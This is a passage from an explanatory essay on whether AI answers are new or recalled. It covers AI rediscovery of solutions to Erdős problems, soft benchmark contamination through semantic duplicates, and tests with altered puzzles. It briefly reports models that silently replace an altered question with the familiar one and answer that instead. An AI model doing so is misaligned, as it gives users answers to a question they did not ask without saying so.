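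In the formula, this reply means that the find rate has risen, perhaps to about 95%. Later events allow a rough check. In December 2025, about two months after the GPT-5 search, Google's Aletheia went through the problems still marked open, and nine of those it addressed turned out to have solutions in the literature. Seven of the nine have lower numbers than Problem 1079, which was among GPT-5's ten successes, so they were presumably on the website when GPT-5 searched. In that case GPT-5 found ten existing solutions and missed at least seven, a find rate of at most 59%. At that rate, a failed search lowers a 70% chance that a solution existed to about 49%.

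This is a crude estimate from one model and one kind of question. It leaves out any solutions that nobody has yet rediscovered, and counting those would lower the rate further. Newer models may well do better, since the mathematician Timothy Gowers found GPT-5 significantly better than GPT-4 at tracking down references.

Problem 333 was one of the seven. When Barreto announced on Christmas morning that it had been solved for the first time, Aletheia had already identified the existing solution. Barreto took the correction well and asked the site's members to search the literature more carefully, adding that he had now made this mistake twice.

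Feng and colleagues found that checking for earlier solutions was the longest and hardest part of their project, harder than checking the proofs. At one point they counted nine new solutions by Aletheia, but they ended with four. The count fell during their own final investigation, again when they showed the results privately to outside experts, and again after publication. Each group of readers knew of papers that the previous ones had missed. They say mathematicians very rarely duplicate old results in this way. They suspect AI solutions to Erdős problems do so often because the solutions are too simple to have attracted attention when a human found them.

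A failed search is good evidence that no earlier answer existed when the question is precise, an answer would most likely be in published papers, and the same search has succeeded on comparable cases. The evidence is stronger when people with different training have also searched and found nothing. Several experts and two unrelated models are unlikely to miss a paper for the same reason, so each additional failure adds some evidence.

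Failed searches are much weaker evidence when they miss the same sources. If the surveyor asks his chatbot to look for earlier answers, it will send its queries to a search engine much like the one he used. Both searches will miss a textbook that neither engine has indexed, so the second failure will add little to the first. The textbook may still be in the training data, because a model can learn from licensed and private material that its search tool can't open. Its search could therefore fail on the material he most needs to rule out.

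Searchers can also share a wrong idea of where to look. Problem 397 is a variant of a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Someone searching research papers would not find it, but a model is likely to have seen competition problems in training. A passing remark in a 1981 paper answers Problem 1089, though the paper's authors seem not to have noticed that they had answered a question of Erdős's.

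Checking a proof by computer can show that it is correct, but not that it is new. Many AI proofs are now written in Lean, a language in which a program verifies every step, and a copied proof passes that check as easily as an original one.

### What has happened to the Erdős problems since

On January 4, 2026, ten days after the embarrassment over Problem 333, Barreto and his friend Liam Price had a solution to Problem 728 from GPT-5.2 Pro. According to Quanta Magazine, nobody could find an earlier proof this time. Tao called it a milestone. He wrote that, to the best of the community's knowledge, the result was not in the literature, although people had found similar results with similar proofs. He added that in most of the previous cases, people had eventually found an earlier solution. Barreto stresses that the argument closely follows earlier human work.

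Scientific American reported that, by February 2026, AI tools had helped move about 100 problems into the site's "solved" column, mostly by finding old solutions. The Decoder describes Tao's warning that many of the easier problems have never received serious study, so fifty years without a solution may mean only that nobody tried. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) cautions against treating Aletheia's 13 out of 700 as a success rate, because the 13 include old solutions that the system merely found, and nobody had independently confirmed that all 700 problems were open.

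The case for novelty became much stronger in the spring, when models began to solve problems that many people had worked on, such as number 1196, a 60-year-old problem that Price solved with a single prompt. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) explains that mathematicians had started from Erdős's own probabilistic framing, whereas the model's route led to a proof in less than a page. The specialists who had spent years on the problem were well placed to recognise an existing proof, and they accepted this one as new.

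Even more people were following the unit distance conjecture, which OpenAI's model disproved in May. Most mathematicians believed the conjecture was true, so an earlier counterexample would have been news. Gowers wrote that if a human had submitted the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, he would have recommended acceptance without hesitation.

Bloom has long been sceptical of treating his list as a measure of AI progress. In their paper on FrontierMath Erdős, Adamczewski and Bloom note that many of the problems AI has solved were obscure and were solved with small changes to well-known techniques. They except the unit distance problem and Problems 146 and 183, which were famous in their fields and had been the subject of many papers. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, includes the solutions to 146 and 183.

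Two other results in that batch show that a theorem can be new while important parts of its proof are not. OpenAI had announced that there had been no progress on the main result of these problems for at least a decade. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that one proof, about packing balls in spaces of very high dimension, depends on an argument from a 2016 paper that OpenAI's paper presented as its own. The other, about a property of mathematical groups, combines ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Anyone who had searched only for the final theorems would have found nothing. OpenAI has since changed its announcement.

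On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, and Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 42% came with a complete Lean proof. One of the papers proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Number theorists had never excluded zeros from a strip of any fixed width, so nobody had to search the literature to know that the result was new. Willems reports in *Erdős problems in the AI era* that 576 of the 1,221 problems on Bloom's website had been resolved by October 17, up from 420 of 1,105 a year earlier. The increase includes human proofs and old proofs that were rediscovered.

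FrontierMath Erdős is the cleanest comparison, because Bloom chose its 68 problems in advance for their difficulty and interest. In the first tests, with a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them and four other models solved none. By October 29, AI systems and mathematicians had solved 17 in total, many of them in OpenAI's October release. Epoch AI, the research group that runs the test, argues that no proof of any of the 68 was known as of August 2026, so a model whose training data ends before then can't have learned one. That argument also depends on a failed search, since "known" means known to Bloom and to the mathematicians who follow these problems. But most of the 68 have had decades of attention from people who would have recognised a solution, compared with one afternoon for the surveyor's question.

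## Why new wording does not mean new content

Suppose the surveyor searched all of the model's training data and found that nobody had ever asked how to divide such a field among three heirs. He would conclude, by step 3 of his argument, that the model had no earlier answer to learn from. But a baking website might have carried a puzzle about a lopsided cake with icing along one edge, which three children must share so that each gets the same amount of cake and some of the icing. A method that solves one problem also solves the other, though the two share almost no words.

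### Exact and semantic duplicates

An exact duplicate is a training item that contains a test question word for word, apart from formatting. A semantic duplicate is a training item that is worded differently from the test question, but learning to solve it is enough to solve the question. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) use both terms in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* and call contamination by semantic duplicates "soft".

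For example, one task in MBPP, a test made up of short programming tasks for beginners, is to write a function that takes a list containing other lists and returns all the elements in a single list. The training data of the model Olmo 3 includes a function that does the same thing, with a brief description of its input and output. The test's own solution keeps a pile of unfinished lists and works through it, whereas the function in the training data calls itself whenever it reaches a list inside a list. The wording and the code are both different, but a model that has learned to write the function in the training data can do the MBPP task.

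Some pairs are harder to recognise. Another MBPP task is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. Its duplicate is to find the largest sum of any run of neighbouring numbers in a list. Counting each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1 turns the first problem into the second. The example in the duplicate is wrong, giving 11 as the sum of 2, 4, −3 and 5, but the solution uses the standard method.

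Spiesberger and colleagues had a language model sort 2,350 duplicate pairs by type. The pairs came from MBPP and CodeForces, a collection of programming contest problems. In 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs, the two problems had different statements but needed the same algorithm. Plain paraphrases in the same language made up only 10% and 19%, respectively. The rest included near-copies, more general versions of the test problem, and versions in another programming language or in Chinese.

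Such pairs can exist even if nobody copied the test. An earlier version of the study, posted online as *soft contamination*, notes that people can come up with similar examples independently. Programming teachers have presumably assigned the list-flattening exercise thousands of times without hearing of MBPP.

### Janet's ducks

Researchers knew by 2023 that rewording could hide a test question. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had a language model rewrite the questions of several well-known tests, then trained small models on the rewritten versions. One question began "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day", and in the rewritten version the ducks "produce 16 eggs each day".

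After this training, Meta's Llama 2 13B rose from 29% to 95% on GSM8K, the school mathematics test that contains the duck question. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, it rose from 55% to 86%, roughly the level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. A common filter that looks for runs of ten words shared with the test caught none of the rewritten MMLU questions the researchers tried it on, in English or in Chinese translation.

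Real training material also contains reworded test questions. A test called MATH includes a question on how many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11, and the training set published with it includes one on how many positive three-digit numbers are divisible by 11.

The models were trained on the rewritten MMLU questions 16 times and then tested on the originals, so the score increases don't show whether the training would have helped with any other question. The increases also don't show what happens when the training data contains only a few reworded questions among a great deal of other text.

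Yang and colleagues asked other researchers to debate whether it counts as contamination to train a model on a test question's puzzle with different names and numbers. In a GSM8K test question, Emil is 19, and when he turns 24 he will be half his father's age and twice his brother's. A training question sets the same puzzle about Diane, who is 16 and will reach that point at 30. Both ask for the sum of the other two people's present ages, which is 50 in Emil's case and 47 in Diane's. A model that copied Diane's answer would get Emil's wrong, but one that had learned how to solve her puzzle could solve his. Yang and colleagues suspected that training on such pairs teaches models little beyond the pattern. By the definition that Spiesberger and colleagues use, the two questions are semantic duplicates.

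### Searching the data behind Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for Olmo 3, so Spiesberger and colleagues could look directly for semantic duplicates in it. They searched all of the post-training data and a random 1% of the much larger pre-training data, about 260 gigabytes of text in total.

The researchers first turned each text into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each test question, they selected the 0.1% of training items with the closest embeddings. Two texts can be close just because they share a topic, so the researchers took up to 100 of these candidates from each of five datasets and asked Google's Gemini 3 Flash whether each was a duplicate. A stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, then rechecked the pairs that Flash had judged to be duplicates.

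They found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP problem and for about 76% of the CodeForces problems. Easier contest problems were more likely to have a duplicate.

The researchers labelled 190 pairs by hand to measure the errors of the judge, Flash. It recognised at least 96% of the pairs that set the same task. When the training problem was a more general version of the test problem, it missed 30% of the CodeForces pairs and 17% of the MBPP pairs. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of any kind of non-duplicate. Because it missed more than it wrongly accepted, the researchers regard their figures as lower bounds.

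For MBPP this is convincing, because the judge accepted 40% of the pairs sampled from the closest 0.1%, far more than false alarms could explain. The CodeForces figure is a little less certain. The search found only a few duplicates per problem among hundreds of candidates, so even a low rate of false alarms could account for some of them, though the recheck should have removed many of those false alarms.

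Olmo 3's developers had already tried to remove test questions from their data. Spiesberger and colleagues ran several published filters, including those that Anthropic and OpenAI have described, on the duplicates they had found. The most effective filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates. All of them together removed 11%, and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates. These figures may slightly understate how well the filters work, because the developers' own filtering may already have removed the duplicates that are easiest to catch. But Spiesberger and colleagues also found exact duplicates of about half of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which the developers had reported a score. They have since corrected this.

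Material other than duplicates can also help. Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, note that solution fragments and discussions of a question can remain after a company removes the question itself. Their experiment is weak evidence that models use such leftovers. They had models garble 100 multiple-choice questions and found that several garbled versions together sometimes led to better scores than one careful copy. They attribute this to contaminated memory, but several attempts at restating a question might help for other reasons.

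Some developers still rely on shared wording to find test items in their training data. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a scan for runs of eight tokens and acknowledges that it will not find a paraphrased or translated test item. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026) reports that a similar tool found 17 contaminated documents among about 160 million written by language models, and concludes that all the reported scores are trustworthy. That conclusion is mistaken, because the scan could have missed reworded test items. Other developers have begun to compare meaning as well as wording. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) reports checking 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test questions in both ways.

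### Practising on murder mysteries

Finding duplicates doesn't show that they raise scores, so Spiesberger and colleagues tested this by training models on some. They used 250 murder mysteries from a test called MuSR. Each is a long story with two suspects, generated from an outline of the evidence, such as who had a motive and who had the opportunity. They made semantic duplicates by generating a new story from each outline, sometimes after changing details that didn't affect the solution. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote worked solutions.

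They then trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the mysteries. This raised its score on the other half from 66% to as much as 88%, although it had practised neither those mysteries nor duplicates of them. It did no better than this on the mysteries whose duplicates it had practised.

The researchers repeated the experiment with ZebraLogic and MBPP. The table shows scores on the half of each test that the model had not practised. The last column shows scores after training on non-duplicate items that were close to the test questions by the embedding measure.

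| Test | Before training | Exact duplicates | Semantic duplicates | Similar items only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66% | 87% | 86–88% | 65–69% |
| ZebraLogic | 37% | 43% | 28–37% | 23% |
| MBPP | 46% | 49% | 54% | 49% |

Training on semantic duplicates clearly helped on MuSR, helped somewhat on MBPP and did not help on ZebraLogic, where one heavily altered set made the model worse. The ZebraLogic results are hard to interpret because Olmo 3 had already trained on exact copies of many of the puzzles.

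Training on merely similar items gave no clear gain on any of the tests, so the researchers conclude that a shared topic can't explain the improvement. The evidence for this is weaker for MuSR than for MBPP, because even the closest items in the training data were not much like a MuSR mystery.

### Four in ten thousand

Those models were trained almost entirely on duplicates, which is not how companies train models. For a more realistic test, Spiesberger and colleagues estimated how often duplicates occur naturally. If 40% of the 0.1% of training items closest to a given MBPP task are duplicates of it, then about 4 in 10,000 training items are duplicates of that task (0.4 × 0.001 = 0.0004). They mixed duplicates of 125 murder mysteries into ordinary training material, so that a set of 10,000 examples included four duplicates of each mystery, and tested the models on the other 125 mysteries.

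The resulting models solved more of those unpractised mysteries than models trained on clean material. Olmo 3 solved 62% instead of 51%. Of two slightly larger models, Qwen3 solved 69% instead of 59%, and Qwen3.5 solved 75% instead of 63%. Training on exact duplicates helped the Qwen models about as much on unpractised mysteries. On the practised ones, Qwen3.5 scored 100% after training on exact duplicates and 78% after training on semantic duplicates, so it had apparently memorised the exact copies and also learned something more general.

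This rate is hard to call natural for the murder mysteries, because it comes from beginners' programming tasks, which are very common in training data, and the search found no duplicates of the mysteries. The rate also applies to each mystery separately, so together the duplicates made up 5% of the training examples. The result for Olmo 3 is also partly due to a decline in the model it was compared with, whose accuracy fell during the second half of training from 57% to 51%, which is about what guessing would achieve with two suspects.

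One accident suggests that such gains can go unnoticed. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) discloses that the developers of the model Soofi S had trained it on paraphrased questions from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Their software had classified the test as training material because its files were labeled "train". The developers tracked the model's scores throughout this stage and would have investigated a sudden jump on one test, but they saw only a slow rise that looked the same as real improvement.

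### How far the practice carries

Shallow generalisation is improvement that extends to unseen items of the same test but not to related tests. Spiesberger and colleagues looked for it by giving the trained models a second test from a similar field. Training Olmo 3 on MuSR did not improve its score on TrueDetective, another set of mysteries, and training it on ZebraLogic did not improve its score on ARC-Challenge. However, training it on semantic duplicates of MBPP raised its score on HumanEval, another programming test, from 55% to 67%.

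The evidence that practice helps with unseen items of the same test is therefore stronger than the evidence that it doesn't help with other tests. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective both before and after practice. Guessing would give about 24%, so the test might be too hard to show a modest improvement. ARC-Challenge consists of science questions, which have little to do with logic puzzles. HumanEval was the best match of the three, and the gains did carry over to it. The researchers acknowledge that flat scores on their comparison tests are only weak evidence.

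They also studied only small models. The largest companies train on far more text, much of it rephrased by other models on purpose, so their data probably contains more semantic duplicates than Olmo 3's. How much these duplicates contribute to the scores of today's best models is unknown.

A model may have practised the type of puzzle a user invents, even if it has never seen that particular puzzle. Suppose someone writes a puzzle about four neighbours, with clues for working out who owns the parrot and who plays the trombone. No search will find it, and the user can be certain that it was never in the training data, but it is the same type of puzzle as those in ZebraLogic. When Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's data for close matches to ZebraLogic, they found exact copies, and most of the other matches were easier puzzles of this type. People usually invent puzzles by adapting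 types they already know, and those are the types a model is most likely to have practised.

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) describes contamination as "distributional" when "the item is new, but the template is not." The paper stresses that this leaves no sign in the score. A user who sees a correct answer cannot tell how much practice the model has had.

This shouldn't bother the surveyor if he only plans to bring the chatbot more fields to divide, since practice on problems of that kind is what he would hope it had. The trained models in the MuSR experiment did solve mysteries they had never seen. But if he concludes that a program able to divide his field can probably also work out where a disputed boundary runs, he is relying on carry-over that shallow generalisation lacks. He could do a rough check by asking it a boundary question he already knows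 the answer to.

### The comparison with students

A mathematics teacher might find all of this unremarkable, on the view that learning means picking up a method from many examples and applying it to a new case. Students work through old exam papers so that they can answer questions they haven't seen, and nobody accuses them of copying when the real exam contains another quadratic equation. The surveyor also learned to divide land by doing exercises.

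Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, offer some evidence for this view. They estimated how strongly each of 5 million training documents had influenced the answers of two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. The estimate approximates how the probability of an answer would have changed if the document had been missing from training. Each model was given 80 questions, half about facts, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and half on simple mathematics, such as finding the slope of a line.

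For the factual questions, the answer appeared in one of the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For the mathematics questions it almost never did, even when the answer was somewhere among the 5 million documents. A document that influenced the answer to one slope problem also tended to influence the answers to others, and many of the most influential documents showed how to calculate a slope, in a formula or in code. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models' approach is "unlike retrieval" and closer to applying a general procedure.

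The researchers chose tasks that the models could already do reliably, and they examined only a small sample of the training data. Their results also concern problems of the same type with different numbers. This is compatible with the results on soft contamination, because a model that has learned to calculate slopes from worked examples has practised that type of problem. Ruis and colleagues emphasise that the procedure works on new cases, while Spiesberger and colleagues stress that it may work only on cases of the same kind.

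The teacher can set an unfamiliar problem to find out whether a student understands more than the routine, because the teacher knows which exercises the class has done. The surveyor doesn't know what the model has practised, so he can't tell whether his field was an unfamiliar problem or one of thousands of the same type.

Spiesberger and colleagues discuss the more radical objection that shallow generalisation may be good enough. If companies train models on nearly every common task, users will rarely ask for anything outside the families of tasks the models have practised. The researchers accept that this may be a reasonable way to build useful systems, but reply that developers should then say so when they report scores, and that skill at many practised tasks may not amount to skill at unfamiliar ones. They also warn against reading their study as a debunking of AI, because they think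 the gains on such tests are real, though partly shallow.

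## What changing a known puzzle shows

The surveyor cannot tell how much practice a model has had, but someone who starts from a famous puzzle can be almost certain that the model has learned from it, because the puzzle and its solution are all over the web. That person can change the puzzle and see whether the answer changes too. If it does, many users credit the model with reasoning, and if it doesn't, sceptics decide that the model was only reciting.

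### Two ways to change a river crossing

In the classic puzzle, a farmer must get a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds the farmer and one other item. Without the farmer there, the wolf will eat the goat, or the goat will eat the cabbage. The goat has to go first, because taking anything else leaves a dangerous pair behind. The farmer then takes the wolf over, brings the goat back, takes the cabbage over and returns for the goat, which makes seven crossings.

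A surface change alters a puzzle's names, numbers or order but not how it is solved. If the river-crossing puzzle has a fox, a hen and a sack of barley instead of a wolf, a goat and a cabbage, the hen still crosses first and the remaining steps are the same. The new puzzle is a semantic duplicate of the old one, so a model that has memorised the classic solution only needs to swap the nouns. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence of reasoning, though a wrong answer would be more informative because the new puzzle is no harder than the original.

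A trickier surface change keeps the names but swaps the roles. Suppose the wolf eats both goats and cabbages, and the goat doesn't eat cabbages. The same method works, but now the wolf must go first. If a model repeats the familiar solution and takes the goat first, the wolf will eat the cabbage.

A structural change alters a puzzle's logic so that the familiar answer becomes wrong. *ICL Optimized Fragility* (2025) uses a version of the river-crossing puzzle in which the boat has three separate, secure compartments, so the farmer can load everything and cross once. But the old seven-crossing plan still works, because the puzzle only requires the farmer to cross "effectively" without anything being eaten. Asking for the fewest crossings would make the familiar answer clearly wrong.

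*GIM* (2026), a collection of test problems, includes a river crossing with several structural changes at once. The traveller weighs 60 kg and the raft holds 70 kg. The wolf and the goat weigh 10 kg each and the cabbage 1 kg, and the usual pairs can't be left together. A 1 kg dove gives 5 kg of lift to anyone holding it. The shortest solution takes three crossings: the traveller takes the goat and the dove, returns with the dove, then takes the wolf, the cabbage and the dove, for a net load of 67 kg. Four leading models, including GPT 5.4 and Claude 4.6 Opus, averaged 0.80 out of 1 on their highest thinking settings, with partial credit allowed.

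Repeating the classic solution does not give three crossings, so a correct answer with correct working is good evidence that the model used the new weights. A wrong answer is harder to interpret, because the changes also made the puzzle more difficult.

### Experiments from 2023 and 2024

The scores from the best-known experiments with altered questions no longer apply to current models, but people still copy the experiments' designs and quote their conclusions.

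*Testing the cognitive limits of large language models* (Perez-Cruz and Shin, 2024) uses a logic puzzle that went viral in 2015. Cheryl gives her friends Albert and Bernard ten possible dates for her birthday, in May, June, July and August. She tells Albert only the month and Bernard only the day. Albert says he doesn't know the date but is sure that Bernard doesn't either. This rules out May and June, because each contains a day that appears only once on the list, and Bernard would have known the date if Cheryl had told him that day. Two more similar remarks leave only 16 July.

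GPT-4 solved the original puzzle three times out of three, and explained it differently each time. Researchers writing for the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, then changed the names and months but not the days, which made the answer 16 April. GPT-4's reasoning was wrong in all three attempts, though one ended on the right date. In the other two it referred to May and June, which were no longer in the puzzle. Three attempts are very few. Still, the stray months are better evidence of recitation than the wrong answers are, because poor logic alone would not explain them.

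Surface changes lowered scores less on school arithmetic. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, the test that includes the question about Janet's ducks, into templates and made 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Most of the 25 models did worse on the new versions, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. GPT-4o's drop was negligible.

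The researchers were also surprised that some small models' scores varied by 12 to 15 points between sets of 100 questions, although the steps were the same. Luck alone could produce a spread that large. If a model had a fixed 80% chance of getting each question right, its scores would be expected to spread over about 18 points across 50 such sets.

Mirzadeh and colleagues then added remarks that seem relevant but aren't. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, though five of Sunday's are a bit small. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. All the models did much worse with such additions, and the accuracy of one small model fell by more than 65%. The researchers took this as a sign that models match patterns instead of reasoning. But they didn't test any people, and a pupil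 whose textbooks never include an irrelevant number might subtract the five as well.

Tests of structural changes began even earlier. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, altered stories that psychologists use to test whether children understand false beliefs. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and can't see inside. GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability to the correct continuation, in which she believes the bag contains chocolate. Ullman then made the bag transparent, and the model still gave that continuation 95%. It gave 98% when Sam couldn't read, and 87% when she had filled the bag and written the label herself.

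Ullman later corrected one of his results. He had first reported that the model did not favour popcorn when the transparent-bag story went on to what Sam loves eating, but an extra space in his prompt had changed the answer. Without the space, the model favoured popcorn, as it should. People who try a puzzle only once at home can be misled by similar accidents.

He argues that such failures should outweigh a high average score. If a machine gets a hundred small multiplications right and then fails completely on 213 × 261, he writes, nobody should credit it with 99% success at multiplying, because it has probably not learned a general method. This is a good argument against crediting GPT-3.5 with a robust understanding of belief, but it doesn't identify what the model lacked. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) investigated that in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* by editing the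 transparent-container story in small steps. Their results suggest that models often failed to infer that a person who sees a transparent container knows what is in it. A model could fail to make that inference and still be able to work out what follows from a belief.

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, changed the rules of 11 familiar tasks. In base 10, 27 + 62 is 89, but in base 9, which has no digit above 8, it is 100. Adding columns and carrying works the same way in both, but the familiar answer is wrong in base 9. When told to work step by step, GPT-4 added two-digit numbers correctly 98% of the time in base 10 and 39% of the time in base 9. Its accuracy at judging whether opening chess moves were legal fell from 88% to 54% when the knights and bishops were swapped, and guessing would get 50%.

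Wu and colleagues checked whether GPT-4 understood base 9 by asking it for the number after a given one, a control that home testers usually leave out. It was right 90% of the time, so misunderstanding the rule explains only a small part of the drop. GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in 9 and 11, so practice seems to have mattered. But when the prompt contained 16 worked examples, its score in base 9 rose to 88%. The researchers conclude that one model can both reason and recite, and that the two lie on a continuum.

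In *GPT-4 Can't Reason*, Arkoudas (2023) used the same method as home testers, but with an expert's care. He made up most of his 21 problems and disguised the rest, because nobody outside OpenAI could know which existing tests GPT-4 had learned from. He also read the model's explanations as well as marking its answers. GPT-4 solved none of the problems. When he asked it to choose two numbers in a given range and multiply them, it chose 1405 and 1421 and got the product wrong by 480.

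Arkoudas concluded that GPT-4 was "utterly incapable of reasoning". He answered the objection that people make mistakes too by saying that a person who made these mistakes consistently under repeated questioning would lack basic logical concepts. His test was better than the usual home-made one because he read the model's explanations. But 21 problems, with no record of how other people do on them, are weak evidence for the word "utterly". The verdict also applied to only one model, and less than three years later another OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture.

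### How newer models do

Since late 2024, companies have released reasoning models, which they train to write out many intermediate steps before answering. These models do better on altered puzzles, though the 2025 versions still made many mistakes.

In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) made 149 altered versions of 25 well-known puzzles, each with a different answer from the original. Leading models were nearly perfect on the originals. On the altered versions, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 60%, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 58% and Claude Sonnet 4 54%. GPT-4o, which doesn't write out reasoning steps before it answers, scored 30%. In the typical mistake, which the researchers call "phantom recall", a model confidently gives the stock solution even though it doesn't fit the altered puzzle.

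de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, returned to Ullman's alterations. His stories had been online for years, so they wrote a new one for each of his principles. Reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Claude, were consistently more robust to such changes than earlier models. The researchers think the models had become more reliable at finding the correct solution, and doubt that they had acquired a new way of thinking about other minds.

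The largest recent comparison is less favorable to the models, but it tested them without their thinking modes. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles and removed the trick from each. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, because his horse is named Friday. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, and the answer is that three days have passed. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, solved an average of 85% of the originals and 51% of the altered versions. In about nine out of ten mistakes on the altered riddles, the model had looked for a trick that wasn't there.

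The models varied widely around the average. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 91% of all the riddles right, so it must have solved at least four in five of the altered ones, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the largest drops. The other models would probably also have done better with their thinking modes on. None of these studies includes the models released in the autumn of 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra, and earlier models' failures are a poor guide to how those would do.

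### Other reasons for a wrong answer

When an AI gets a changed puzzle wrong, the change may have made the puzzle harder or even impossible. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tested reasoning models on a puzzle like the farmer's, in which actors and their agents cross a river and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed with three pairs, which takes 11 moves, although it could solve a 31-move version of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. The paper suggests that river crossings of this size are rare online. If so, the model failed because its training data had few examples of them.

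No model solved the puzzle with six or more pairs. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that no solution exists for more than five pairs when the boat holds three people, as it did here. Those failures were therefore not evidence against the models. Even professional researchers had tested models on an unsolvable puzzle, so a home tester should solve an altered puzzle before giving it to a chatbot.

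The model may also have treated the change as a typing error. People who type a famous riddle with one word wrong have usually made a mistake and want the standard answer. A chatbot that ignores the mistake helps them, but in a test of altered puzzles the same behaviour counts as a failure.

*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) includes examples of written working in which models turned an altered puzzle back into the familiar one. One puzzle is based on the multiplying rabbits of the Fibonacci sequence, but its pair is "permanently infertile", so the number of rabbits never changes. A reasoning model interpreted this as temporarily infertile and calculated the usual growth. Another puzzle stated that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, but a model treated this as a typing error and solved the Tower of Hanoi.

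The same study separates failing to notice a change from noticing it and overriding it. The researchers altered problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and had another model judge from the first 15 paragraphs of working whether the solver had understood the new condition. The reasoning model QwQ-32B understood it in 82% of its attempts, against 76% for Qwen2.5-32B, a similar model that doesn't produce long working. But when the models had understood the condition, QwQ got only 49% of answers right and Qwen2.5 got 59%. Given the margins of error, this difference could be due to chance, though a second set of problems gave a similar gap. If the gap is real, longer working gave the model more opportunity to return to the familiar solution.

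A tester can partly rule out the typing-error explanation by adding that the wording is deliberate, or by asking the model to restate the question before it answers. If the model then succeeds, it could solve the altered puzzle all along. Silently correcting the question is still a fault, because a surveyor with an unusual field needs an answer about that field and may not notice that the chatbot has replaced it with an ordinary one.

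Some altered questions have more than one reasonable answer. In an old riddle, a dog crosses a river without a bridge and stays dry, because the river is frozen. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues set their version on a hot, rainy day, and the dog crosses "without getting a single fur wet". They found the open question too loose, so they rewrote it to ask whether the river was more likely frozen or the dog bald, though a person might well refuse to choose. Fascendini and colleagues had planned to accept only one answer to each riddle, but found while marking that some altered riddles also had valid inventive answers. They accepted those in their main results, and the models still did much worse on the altered riddles.

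Finally, the user may have tested a weaker model than they think. Of Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' 149 altered puzzles, o3 solved 48 that GPT-4o got wrong, while GPT-4o solved three that o3 got wrong. In 2025, two people could have given ChatGPT the same puzzle, one using each model, and reached opposite conclusions about what AI could do.

### The same change, tried on people

People also miss changes in wording. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two", even though they know the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. We don't conclude from it that these people can't reason. The Hacker News readers who overlooked the change in the surgeon riddle made much the same mistake.

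A fair test therefore compares how much accuracy drops for the model and for people between the original question and the altered one. If both drop by 30 points, the altered question is probably harder or badly worded. If only the model's accuracy drops, the cause can't be that the altered question is harder for people.

Fascendini and colleagues made this comparison by giving the same riddles to 100 adults at Princeton University. Each person answered three originals and three altered versions on paper, with no time limit. People solved 51% of the originals and 81% of the altered riddles, so the altered riddles were clearly not too hard. The same changes had lowered the models' scores by 34 points.

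This is strong evidence that the models relied on memory, and a further check supports it. The researchers gave each model the first 40% of each original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version.

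One weakness in the comparison with people is that the researchers left out answers from participants who already knew a riddle, so the remaining people had no memorised solution to repeat. The fairest comparison would be with people who know the cowboy riddle by heart, and the Moses illusion suggests that some of them would also say the horse is called Friday. The models also had to give one definitive answer and explain it in a single sentence, which left them little room to work anything out.

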